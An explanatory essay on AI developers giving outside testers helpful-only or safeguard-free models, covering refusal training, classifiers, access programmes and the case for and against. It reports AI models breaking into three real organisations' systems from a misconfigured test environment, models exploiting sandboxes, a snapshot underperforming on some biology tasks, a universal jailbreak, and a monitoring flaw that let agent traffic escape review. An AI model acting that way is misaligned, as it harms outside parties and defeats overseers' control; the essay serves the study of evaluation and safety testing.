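# Giving outside testers AI models without safeguards: what it reveals and what it risks

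## What helpful-only models are and which outside testers receive them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train their AI models to refuse requests for help with weapons, hacking and other serious harm, and they add filters before releasing the models to the public. These safeguards also make it harder to measure how much harm a model could do. If a biologist asks a public chatbot how to make a dangerous virus and it refuses, the biologist learns very little about what the model can do. Developers therefore keep versions that do not refuse, and they give some of these to outside testers, mostly government institutes and specialist testing organisations, and occasionally a panel of scientists.

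The best-known of these versions is the helpful-only model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes them as models that "answer any request, even if the request is harmful". Most of what the public knows about who receives them comes from developers' own posts and from system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe how they tested them. These sources vary in detail, and companies often write only that testers had a model "without safeguards", which could mean several quite different things.

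### The layers of protection on a deployed model

The innermost layer is refusal training. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing (pre-training), then goes through post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Part of post-training teaches the model to decline harmful requests; Anthropic calls this part harmlessness training. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so every copy learns the same habit of refusing. The developer can't switch this habit off, and has to either leave out that part of the training or train the finished model further until it stops refusing. Both methods produce a different set of weights.

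Classifiers are filters, separate from the model, that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A developer can turn them off for one user without changing the model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. The two have the same weights, according to their joint system card, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers that react to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, to attempts at copying the model, and to work on building frontier AI. When one of these classifiers fires in Anthropic's own apps, an older model (at release, Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead and the user gets a notice. Outside programs that reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a block and a stated reason by default.

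As a third layer, developers monitor accounts, count how often each one sets off the filters, and ban the worst offenders. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent months looking for ways around OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it had turned off account bans for the institute's testers. Towards the end, the testers could still find attacks that beat the whole filtering system, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off a large number of flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned first. Turning off bans doesn't change the model's answers, but it gives testers as many tries as they like.

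Testers can also remove one small safeguard without special access by using the API instead of a consumer app. Consumer apps put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before each conversation. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt.

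### Helpful-only models and their near relations

A helpful-only model has been through post-training, so it follows instructions and holds a conversation like the public version, but it lacks the refusals. In practice, the classifiers also have to be off, or they would block its output. Developers make such a model by choosing what to reward in post-training. They often start from an earlier snapshot (a saved copy from some point in training), so the helpful-only model is a stand-in for the one they release. For Mythos 5, Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only snapshot with the final model, though it expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. Although it was helpful-only, the snapshot showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of the biology tasks, which Anthropic considered too few to affect its conclusions.

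A production model with its classifiers off differs from a helpful-only model because its training still leads it to refuse some requests. The two are easy to confuse, partly because of the companies' wording. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the helpful-only version as having no safeguards, and a paragraph later it describes Mythos 5.1 itself the same way, though the two cannot be in the same condition. For several biology and chemistry tests, Anthropic used scores from the helpful-only snapshot because those tests were prone to "refusal-based underperformance", which suggests that Mythos 5.1 itself could still refuse. The difference is clearer in a test of Opus 5, in which Anthropic asked the model to run a harmful influence campaign. The fully trained version refused, so Anthropic could measure the capability only with the helpful-only version,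 which fell well short of running the campaign by itself.

A base model is a model that has been pre-trained but not post-trained. It continues whatever text it gets and has not been trained to refuse requests, or to behave in any other particular way. That makes it awkward to test and less appealing to outsiders. In the discussion under *Model access for third parties*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls that OpenAI gave the base version of GPT-4 liberally to outsiders, but most didn't want it because the post-trained model was so much more useful. The commenter adds that helpful-only models are the ones developers do not give out liberally. This account comes from memory rather than a document, though another participant shared the impression.

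Developers also offer models with fewer safeguards as products. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted security companies and researchers, and describes an update as "more permissive and more capable" for authorised security work in Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, OpenAI also offers versions with fewer guardrails to vetted US government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Participants in the *Model access for third parties* discussion point to two schemes with open applications, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. One participant knows of no similar scheme that lifts the restrictions on AI research.

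These programmes relax safeguards in the customer's field so that the customer can get work done, while a tester wants to know the worst the model can do in any field. The categories overlap, though, since Mythos 5 is both a product for vetted partners and the configuration on which Anthropic runs many of its own capability tests.

### Borrowing a model and holding its weights

In almost every case below where the arrangement is documented, the tester had hosted access, meaning that the model stays on computers the developer controls while the tester sends requests and receives answers. The developer can cap the number of requests, restore a filter, or end access at short notice. A tester who receives the model's weights has a copy that the developer cannot take back. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains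 the reasoning for hosted access, which is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading by giving researchers only the access their work requires.

Open-weight models are an exception, because outside testers can download and alter them without the developer's permission. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen with the note "No company involvement". When OpenAI prepared its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, anyone would be able to train the refusals away, so OpenAI did this itself and trained the model towards harmful uses to estimate the worst case. It did not ask outsiders to repeat the exercise, arguing that few organisations beyond the large developers have the infrastructure for it. Instead, for several weeks it shared records of the test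 runs and details of the training method with outside assessors, whose comments changed the final procedure.

### Where the practice comes from

Helpful-only models started as a research tool. In April 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained some models only on the helpfulness judgements and others on both, which let them study how the two aims conflict. A few months later, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Deep Ganguli and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had crowd workers attack models with different kinds of safety training and compared how well each resisted.

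OpenAI gave outside specialists less protected versions of GPT-4. It began recruiting experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, according to the system card that miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Some of their testing was on an early version that followed instructions but lacked much of the later safety work. METR, then a team within the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in the same period, and the two models are the first entries in its list of evaluations, dated March 2023. In 2024, OpenAI gave GPT-4o's testers snapshots at different stages of "safety mitigation maturity". Unfinished models like these refuse less because their training is incomplete, which is different from a developer building a version that does not refuse.

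Practice elsewhere varied. A 2024 forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* contrasts Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers "turn down or turn off safety filters", with Anthropic, whose brief model card mentioned UK AISI's testing but no special access. The post infers that the institute had only shallow access, since Anthropic would have advertised anything deeper. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on an omission rather than direct evidence.

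### OpenAI

By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors the models it intends to release. It supplies helpful-only models or non-public information when an evaluation needs them. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, organisations that tested cybersecurity and biosafety received the model both with and without safety mitigations. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, which lets an assessor spot a model that is underperforming on purpose. Outside testers in those two fields included SecureBio, Pattern Labs and both governments' institutes, but OpenAI does not say in its account of the testing which of them received the model without mitigations, or whether that version lacked only classifiers or refusal training as well.

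In the clearest case of outsiders using a helpful-only model, OpenAI invited a panel of biology experts to work through their own scenarios from beginning to end, rather than run a benchmark. It did this for ChatGPT Agent (a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer) and again for GPT-5. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a less experienced novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could move a motivated beginner materially closer to carrying out such a project, and the experts noted where it gave step-by-step help and where it only summarised. OpenAI considered the scores when it decided to release both products. The scores are experts' judgements about novices, collected by survey, and no one in the exercise observed a novice attempting the work.

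UK AISI got more than that, and for longer. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only variants, prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off particular protections on request so that the testers could attack one component at a time. The teams met roughly weekly. Each time the institute broke a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and the institute tried again. This work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The helpful-only models were used mainly to test safeguards, not to measure what GPT-5 could do.

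How many guardrails OpenAI removed is less certain than press coverage suggests. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* (2025) says OpenAI handed over models "stripped of any guardrails", but OpenAI described them as variants "with certain guardrails removed". UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but does not list model versions.

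The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had early access to ChatGPT Agent, according to the same account, and later attacked the released product. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a hijacking of the agent in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Testers could do this work with the ordinary model, and OpenAI does not mention a helpful-only version in describing it.

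Another term, "railfree", was in use by June 2026. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, both through the API, along with the raw chain of thought. In listing what OpenAI provided, METR does not specify which safeguards the railfree version lacked. UK AISI is more specific about the copy of the model it was using in July. Its *Incident Report*, on a cyber test in which agents acted against real targets, describes GPT-5.6 Sol with the cyber classifiers disabled, which leaves the refusal training in place.

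### Anthropic

UK AISI had considerably more access in 2025 than in 2024. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave the two institutes models ranging "from completely unprotected versions to models with full safeguards". Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it, step by step, to better protected ones. They saw the classifiers' live scores, so they knew how close each attempt had come to succeeding. Helpful-only versions also served as a baseline for judging harm. When a tester tricked a protected model into answering, evaluators could compare that answer with the helpful-only version's to see whether it was as dangerous.

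People other than officials and professional evaluators have also used such models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude "with safeguards removed". Anthropic hired the participants through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor, and Deloitte graded the plans.

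The record for Mythos 5, in 2026, is clearer about which version testers used. Anthropic states that its expert red teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model) and its uplift trials used the helpful-only snapshot, and some of the experts came from outside the company. In one trial, five teams worked on a catastrophic biological scenario, each with a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and an experienced language model user. In another, seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. Red teamers for Mythos 5.1 also generally used a helpful-only snapshot, which had web search and research tools.

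It is less clear which versions go to outside organisations that run their own evaluations. Anthropic writes that external evaluators test versions "without harmlessness training, with harmlessness training, or both", but does not say in that passage who had which. Some did not have the access they wanted. In the *Model access for third parties* discussion, a commenter states that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, did not have Fable 5 without its restrictions on AI research. Somebody from METR writes that working under Fable's safeguards permanently would badly hurt METR's ability to measure AI research skills. Testers can also get less access to a new model than to an earlier one. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September without giving it to UK AISI beforehand.

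### The companies compared

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, tabulated the deepest access each company gave any outside tester to its flagship models of 2025. The table draws on company documents and, for several firms, survey answers.

| Developer and model | Deepest access given to any outside tester | Longest continuous access before release |
|---|---|---|
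| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preview version with filters off | Over 3 weeks, at most 5 |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not given |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No level given | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No information | No information |

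It would be a mistake to conclude from this that xAI is ahead of everybody and Anthropic is behind Google. The xAI entry rests on the company's own survey answer, which named no testers who could confirm it. Anthropic's entry is blank, even though the company has said publicly that two governments had completely unprotected models. The blank probably reflects what the company reported about Sonnet 4.5 in particular. Z.ai names one partner, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for tests of "general safety issues", a phrase that gives little reason to think the tests needed a helpful-only model. The top category also combines helpful-only and base models, which are very different things for a tester to receive.

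Google's entry is the most informative. The testers, whom the company also does not name, had black-box access to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filters off. On the table's scale, that is one step short of helpful-only, because any refusals Google had trained into the weights were still there.

Outside testers also often have little time. miclchen compiled testing durations from system cards and testers' reports with the help of an AI model, then spot-checked them. The list gives METR about three weeks with GPT-5 and SecureBio eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most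 evaluations of serious risks. Most of the listed durations come without a description of the version tested, so readers cannot tell whether a tester with three days spent them on a model without safeguards or on getting around refusals.

### The American agreements of May 2026

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports that these agreements gave it access to new models before and after their public release. That autumn, it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

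On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated terms for its earlier partnerships. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, states that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards" so that it can evaluate capabilities and risks related to national security. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Staff from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

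The sentence establishes little more than that the practice is routine. "Reduced or removed" covers everything from one disabled classifier to a helpful-only model. NIST does not say how many of the 40 evaluations used such versions, or which developers supplied them. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) treats the sentence as describing what CAISI will do under the new agreements, which is plausible, but the announcement states it as a general fact about developers. The announcement also does not say whether testing in a classified environment means that the government runs the model on its own machines, which would bring the government much closer to holding the weights.

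UK AISI says that, as a trusted testing partner, it can turn off developers' cyber classifiers, and it calls such configurations common practice in frontier evaluations.

### Outside the circle

Most researchers who study these systems are not on any of these lists. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that independent researchers could often sample from models and fine-tune them, but often had no access to base models or to components such as filters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that even evaluators who are given access often work with limited access, limited information and little time. They propose a set of access levels so that testers, companies and regulators can describe access in the same terms. Participants at a May 2026 workshop seem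 to have lacked common terms too, since RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the field has no shared working definition of access or of appropriate safeguards.

The European code comes closest to one. In the passage quoted under *Model access for third parties*, companies that sign the code agree to give evaluation teams, "as appropriate", the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They also agree to weigh the security risks of doing so. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice.

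## The case for giving testers models without safeguards

Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only models and a switch for the classifiers in the lowest of their access levels, which they think suits even a minor update to an existing model. UK AISI had asked for much the same in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025: a helpful-only version, the version the public would get, the ability to turn safeguards off and on, and permission to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on examples of the tester's choosing. Some supporters of deeper access ask for less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists helpful-only models among the things outsiders may need for high-stakes questions, but leaves open whether they are needed for other questions.

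### Refusal and inability

A model that refuses a test question gets no marks, just as if it didn't know the answer, so the test can miss a dangerous capability the model has. Charnock and colleagues list fewer of these false negatives among the benefits of expanding access, and they note that the safeguards on a released model can obscure what it can do.

A tester can count the refusals in the transcripts, and in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many test items were spoiled by refusals. But this count is less helpful than one might expect. Suppose a tester asks two models, A and B, the same 100 questions about dangerous viruses, using first the production version of each model and then a helpful-only version. All the numbers in this example are invented.

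| Result on 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Production version, correct | 20 | 20 |
| Production version, wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Production version, refused | 60 | 60 |
| Helpful-only version, correct | 24 | 76 |
| Helpful-only version, wrong | 76 | 24 |

With only the production versions, the tester cannot tell A from B, even after counting every refusal. Each model got half of the questions it attempted right, and applying that rate to the refused ones would give a total of 50, which is far too high for A and far too low for B. If each model does equally well with and without safeguards on the 40 questions its production version attempted, A could answer only 4 of the 60 it refused, and B could answer 56. The estimate is wrong because models tend to refuse the questions closest to real harm, and their answers to milder questions may be a poor guide to those.

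Charnock and colleagues note that a model's chain of thought can help a tester distinguish a refusal, or a model that merely appears to underperform, from a real limit. It is less useful for learning what the model would have written if it had tried, because that requires someone to get the answer out of the model.

Refusals are also only one cause of false negatives. A model's score depends on its harness (the software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work) and on how long it is allowed to keep trying. OpenAI cites a UK AISI cybersecurity test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget. A helpful-only model can still look harmless in a poor harness, so its score is best read as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

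### Why capability and safeguards need separate tests

A developer who claims that a model could not do serious harm, even without safeguards, needs a capability test with the safeguards off. So does a developer who claims that the model is dangerous but well protected, because how good the safeguards have to be depends on what the model could do without them. This second developer also needs people to attack the safeguards. UK AISI says it wants the fullest picture of a model's capabilities so that it can judge both the level of risk and whether the existing mitigations are sufficient.

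Suppose someone in the invented example finds a jailbreak, a way to get a protected model to answer questions it should refuse. If the safeguards failed completely, model A would give 4 more correct answers and model B would give 56. B's developer has much more reason to spend money on classifiers and monitoring, but it cannot learn this from the production scores.

Safeguards do fail. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes how harmful abilities that developers tried to train away can come back through jailbreaks or further fine-tuning. It cites several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's built-in safety measures. This matters most when outsiders can alter the model, either because its weights have been leaked or published or because customers can fine-tune it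 through an API. Someone who steals the weights can also run the model without the classifiers.

Attackers can bypass a model's safeguards even when the model stays on the developer's computers. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that works across many requests. It got the model to produce prohibited cybersecurity content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. The testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that kept the jailbreak working across turns.

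Casper and colleagues add an argument from engineering. Engineers normally examine the parts of a system separately so that they can trace a fault to its source. A tester who can only send requests to a finished AI system can't examine its filters this way. If a harmful request fails, a classifier may have blocked it, or the model may have refused or had nothing useful to offer, and each explanation would mean something different for the developer. Casper and colleagues call for white-box access, which lets auditors inspect the weights and inner workings and fine-tune the model themselves. A helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse requests, gives testers much less than this, but it meets part of the demand while the weights stay with the developer.

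At least one large developer, OpenAI, treats a model's capability and the performance of its safeguards as separate claims that need different test set-ups, and it wants every report to state which claim it supports. For claims about capability, it writes that "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure". This does not commit OpenAI to giving every outside tester a helpful-only model.

### What it costs a tester to break in

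A tester who has only the production model can try to measure its capability by jailbreaking it first, but the result then depends on the tester's skill at jailbreaking as well as on what the model can do. If the tester gets nothing dangerous out of the model, the model may lack the capability or the jailbreaks may have failed. A more skilled attacker might later get a different result from the same model.

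Breaking safeguards also takes time. UK AISI lists it alongside writing better prompts, fine-tuning, and building tools around the model as a way to bring out what a model can do. The institute allowed one to two weeks for a standard round of tests and several weeks for a round with full expert red teaming. Testers often get less. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, so if it had needed two of them to find a jailbreak, it would have had one day left for measurements.

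### Whether the variant can stand in for the released model

The argument so far assumes that a helpful-only model is the released model minus its refusals, which is often only roughly true. For Mythos 5, for example, an earlier snapshot stood in for the released model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may also change significantly in the last 20 business days before release, making the version testers had too different from the one the public gets. When UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, it called the definition of "sufficiently similar" an open scientific question.

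If the variant is weaker than the released model, the tester gets another false negative, this time without refusals as a warning sign. If it is stronger, the tester overstates the danger. Tests on the real product don't have this problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends simple querying of an AI system partly because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Results from a helpful-only model may not be, since the public never uses that model.

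The advocates' best reply is to ask for both versions, as UK AISI did, and preferably for two versions of the same snapshot. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had such a pair for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for the version meant to represent the launch model and for a "railfree" version, its term for helpful-only, of the same snapshot. A tester with both can first give them ordinary tasks that neither refuses. If the scores match, the helpful-only version's results on dangerous tasks become more credible, though the match doesn't prove that the two versions have the same knowledge about viruses.

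### Why the tester should be an outsider

A developer could satisfy everything above by running the tests itself, and Anthropic already runs many of its capability tests on helpful-only snapshots. A developer might even run them better than an outsider would. Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic's reflections on an early audit by METR, in which the company says that getting a model to perform near its limits is a hard research problem and that most of the expertise is inside AI companies. They conclude that developers should help auditors, but the same point supports leaving the tests to developers about as well.

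The advocates answer that a company shouldn't grade its own work. It has money at stake, and it chooses which risks to test, how hard to push the model and which results to publish. Charnock and colleagues point to cases where developers reported only results with the safeguards on, which made their systems look less dangerous than they might be after a jailbreak. An outsider with a helpful-only model could catch this. UK AISI says independent evaluators often have legitimacy because they have no conflict of interest, including when choosing which risks to examine, and that this supports public confidence. It doesn't claim they can certify a model as safe, because it considers the science too young.

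Outside testing with too little access may be worse than none. Casper and colleagues argue that a weak audit can create unjustified trust and so prevent closer scrutiny. An independent tester who published only Model B's score of 20 correct answers out of 100 would do this, even while acting in good faith.

There is some evidence that outsiders find things insiders have missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its system for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one, changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel agents' traffic, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor it. The case supports outside scrutiny in general, but it only indirectly supports giving testers helpful-only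 models, because METR was testing the company's monitoring rather than a model's dangerous knowledge.

Governments have a further argument for access. To know which tests matter, an evaluator needs a detailed account of how an attack could unfold and who might attempt it, and UK AISI says that this often requires highly sensitive information. State evaluators can build this information into their tests, but companies can't if they aren't allowed to see it. The institute also has reasons not to hand over its finished tests, since it wants guarantees that developers won't log its queries and hopes to earn their trust without revealing its full methods. In these cases, the developer has to give the tester the model, or at least access to it. This is a strong argument for giving access to a few government bodies, but it does little to support access for private organisations such as SecureBio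 and METR, whose case rests on independence and skill.

That independence has limits. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published. As *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, developers also decide who gets access, so a tester who writes a harsh report may have to worry about getting access to the next model. Casper and colleagues compare this to other kinds of auditing, where companies that choose their own auditors look for lenient ones.

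Better terms could fix some of this. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have now promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. For that kind of work, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and take no payment that depends on their findings. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unwelcome conclusions. The same terms could apply to evaluators who work elsewhere, and they would give a developer much less control than OpenAI has through its right to approve METR's whole post. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. If developers used these clauses to hide bad results, the public would see mostly good ones.

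Charnock and colleagues, who support giving testers such models, concede in their paper on external access that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack. They treat this as an extreme case, and they expect controlled access, contracts and vetting to keep the risk low enough to be worth taking.

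## The case for keeping such models inside the company

The case for keeping helpful-only models inside the company is mostly about accidents. Even a tester the developer trusts completely can lose a password, hire someone careless, or connect a test machine to the wrong network. Supporters of restriction can also argue that outsiders can check a developer's tests without access to the model, an approach OpenAI has tried.

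### More holders, more ways in

If a developer has a 5% chance of a serious security breach in a given year and each of five outside testers has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one of the six organisations suffers a breach is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98⁵, or about 14%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the breaches are independent. More careful testers would lower this figure, but each one still adds some risk, unless it also finds holes in the developer's own defences, as METR did at Anthropic.

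The harm from a breach would depend on what the tester holds. Almost every documented tester has hosted access, so a thief would usually get a key that the developer can cancel. This makes the argument weaker than if developers were sending out weights. But a thief with a key to a helpful-only model doesn't need a jailbreak, and the developer could easily miss the theft because testers normally send dangerous requests. The developer may also have no record of those requests. OpenAI gives testers "zero-data retention" where they need it, so it doesn't keep their queries. This protects a government institute's secret questions but leaves the developer with little to search if something goes wrong.

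Anthropic has been reducing access even within the company. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April, when Anthropic judged its Mythos model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Few outside testers could spare that many people, and a company might reasonably hesitate to give its least protected models to an organisation that can't match these defences.

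Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models, as Butcher reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). If he is right, a model isn't safe inside the company either, but that is a weak reason to make more copies of it.

### Who watches the agent

When testers use a chatbot through hosted access, nearly everything stays on the developer's machines. An agent's model also runs there, but its commands run on computers the tester has set up. If the set-up is faulty, the developer may not find out until later.

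In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations from a test environment belonging to its partner Irregular. Neither company knew the environment was connected to the internet. A month later, Anthropic admitted that its security drive had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests live, but generally it ran automated checks on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

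Supporters of restriction can fairly cite this. However, Anthropic had supplied the prompt for these runs and could review the transcripts, so it could have monitored the runs but mostly did not. It also found faults in its internal tests, where models had exploited misconfigured sandboxes (the sealed environments in which agents run) but had not compromised any systems outside them.

### Checking the method instead of the model

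If a developer keeps the model and runs the tests itself, outsiders can still examine how it ran them. OpenAI arranged such a review for its worst-case study of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had expert knowledge, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. To find the most harm it could do, they trained it further for biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and separately for hacking, with 264 practice challenges.

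The retrained model beat OpenAI's o3 model by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models could take over a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company published the ordinary weights and kept the maliciously trained versions to itself.

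METR (2025) was one of the outside reviewers. OpenAI initially gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The company had tried the method first on o4-mini, another of its models, and the transcripts and preliminary results came from that model. The reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers in a meeting. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that would improve the tests, that concerned catastrophic risk, and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

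| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more out of the model | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Requests for information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI says it adopted nine, one more than METR's total. METR rates one other recommendation as partly addressed, which probably explains the difference.

Several of the changes were substantial. METR was especially concerned about ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test had made models look better than they were, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. OpenAI also trained the model on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to give it a better chance, but it still fell short of the experts. Another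 recommendation was to distinguish refusals from inability, and OpenAI published results for a version that no longer refused requests but had no other harmful training.

METR could not find out what score would have counted as High. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. METR could judge how well OpenAI had measured the model, but not whether the thresholds were sensible. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account, as it later did for GPT-5.6 Sol. It asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper from the discussion of the missing thresholds, because it considers drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

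### What a reviewer cannot do

A reviewer depends on the developer's data. If OpenAI had picked unrepresentative transcripts, METR would have struggled to notice. METR also couldn't run the four additional tests that OpenAI did not adopt. OpenAI gave METR reasons for leaving them out, which may have been good, but a tester with the model could have run them anyway.

The gpt-oss case was also unusually well suited to this kind of review. Once the weights were public, anyone with enough money and skill could repeat the study, so OpenAI had a strong incentive to get it right. Outsiders can't repeat a study of a closed model unless the developer gives them access, and closed models are where they most need a way to check the developer's claims. The reason OpenAI gave for choosing a review was the difficulty of the training, not security. That reason doesn't apply to most of the access testers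 ask for, because a tester who receives a finished helpful-only model doesn't have to do the training.

Even after giving a tester the model, a developer can still control what the tester publishes. Under sample contract terms published by OpenAI, anything a tester produces with a non-public version of a model is confidential. Helpful-only versions of closed models normally never become public, so on a plain reading the tester would need OpenAI's approval to publish any result from one, even after the ordinary model had launched.

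The developer's own tests can also miss the problem. In its September 2026 assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A reviewer who saw only those audit results would probably have been reassured too.

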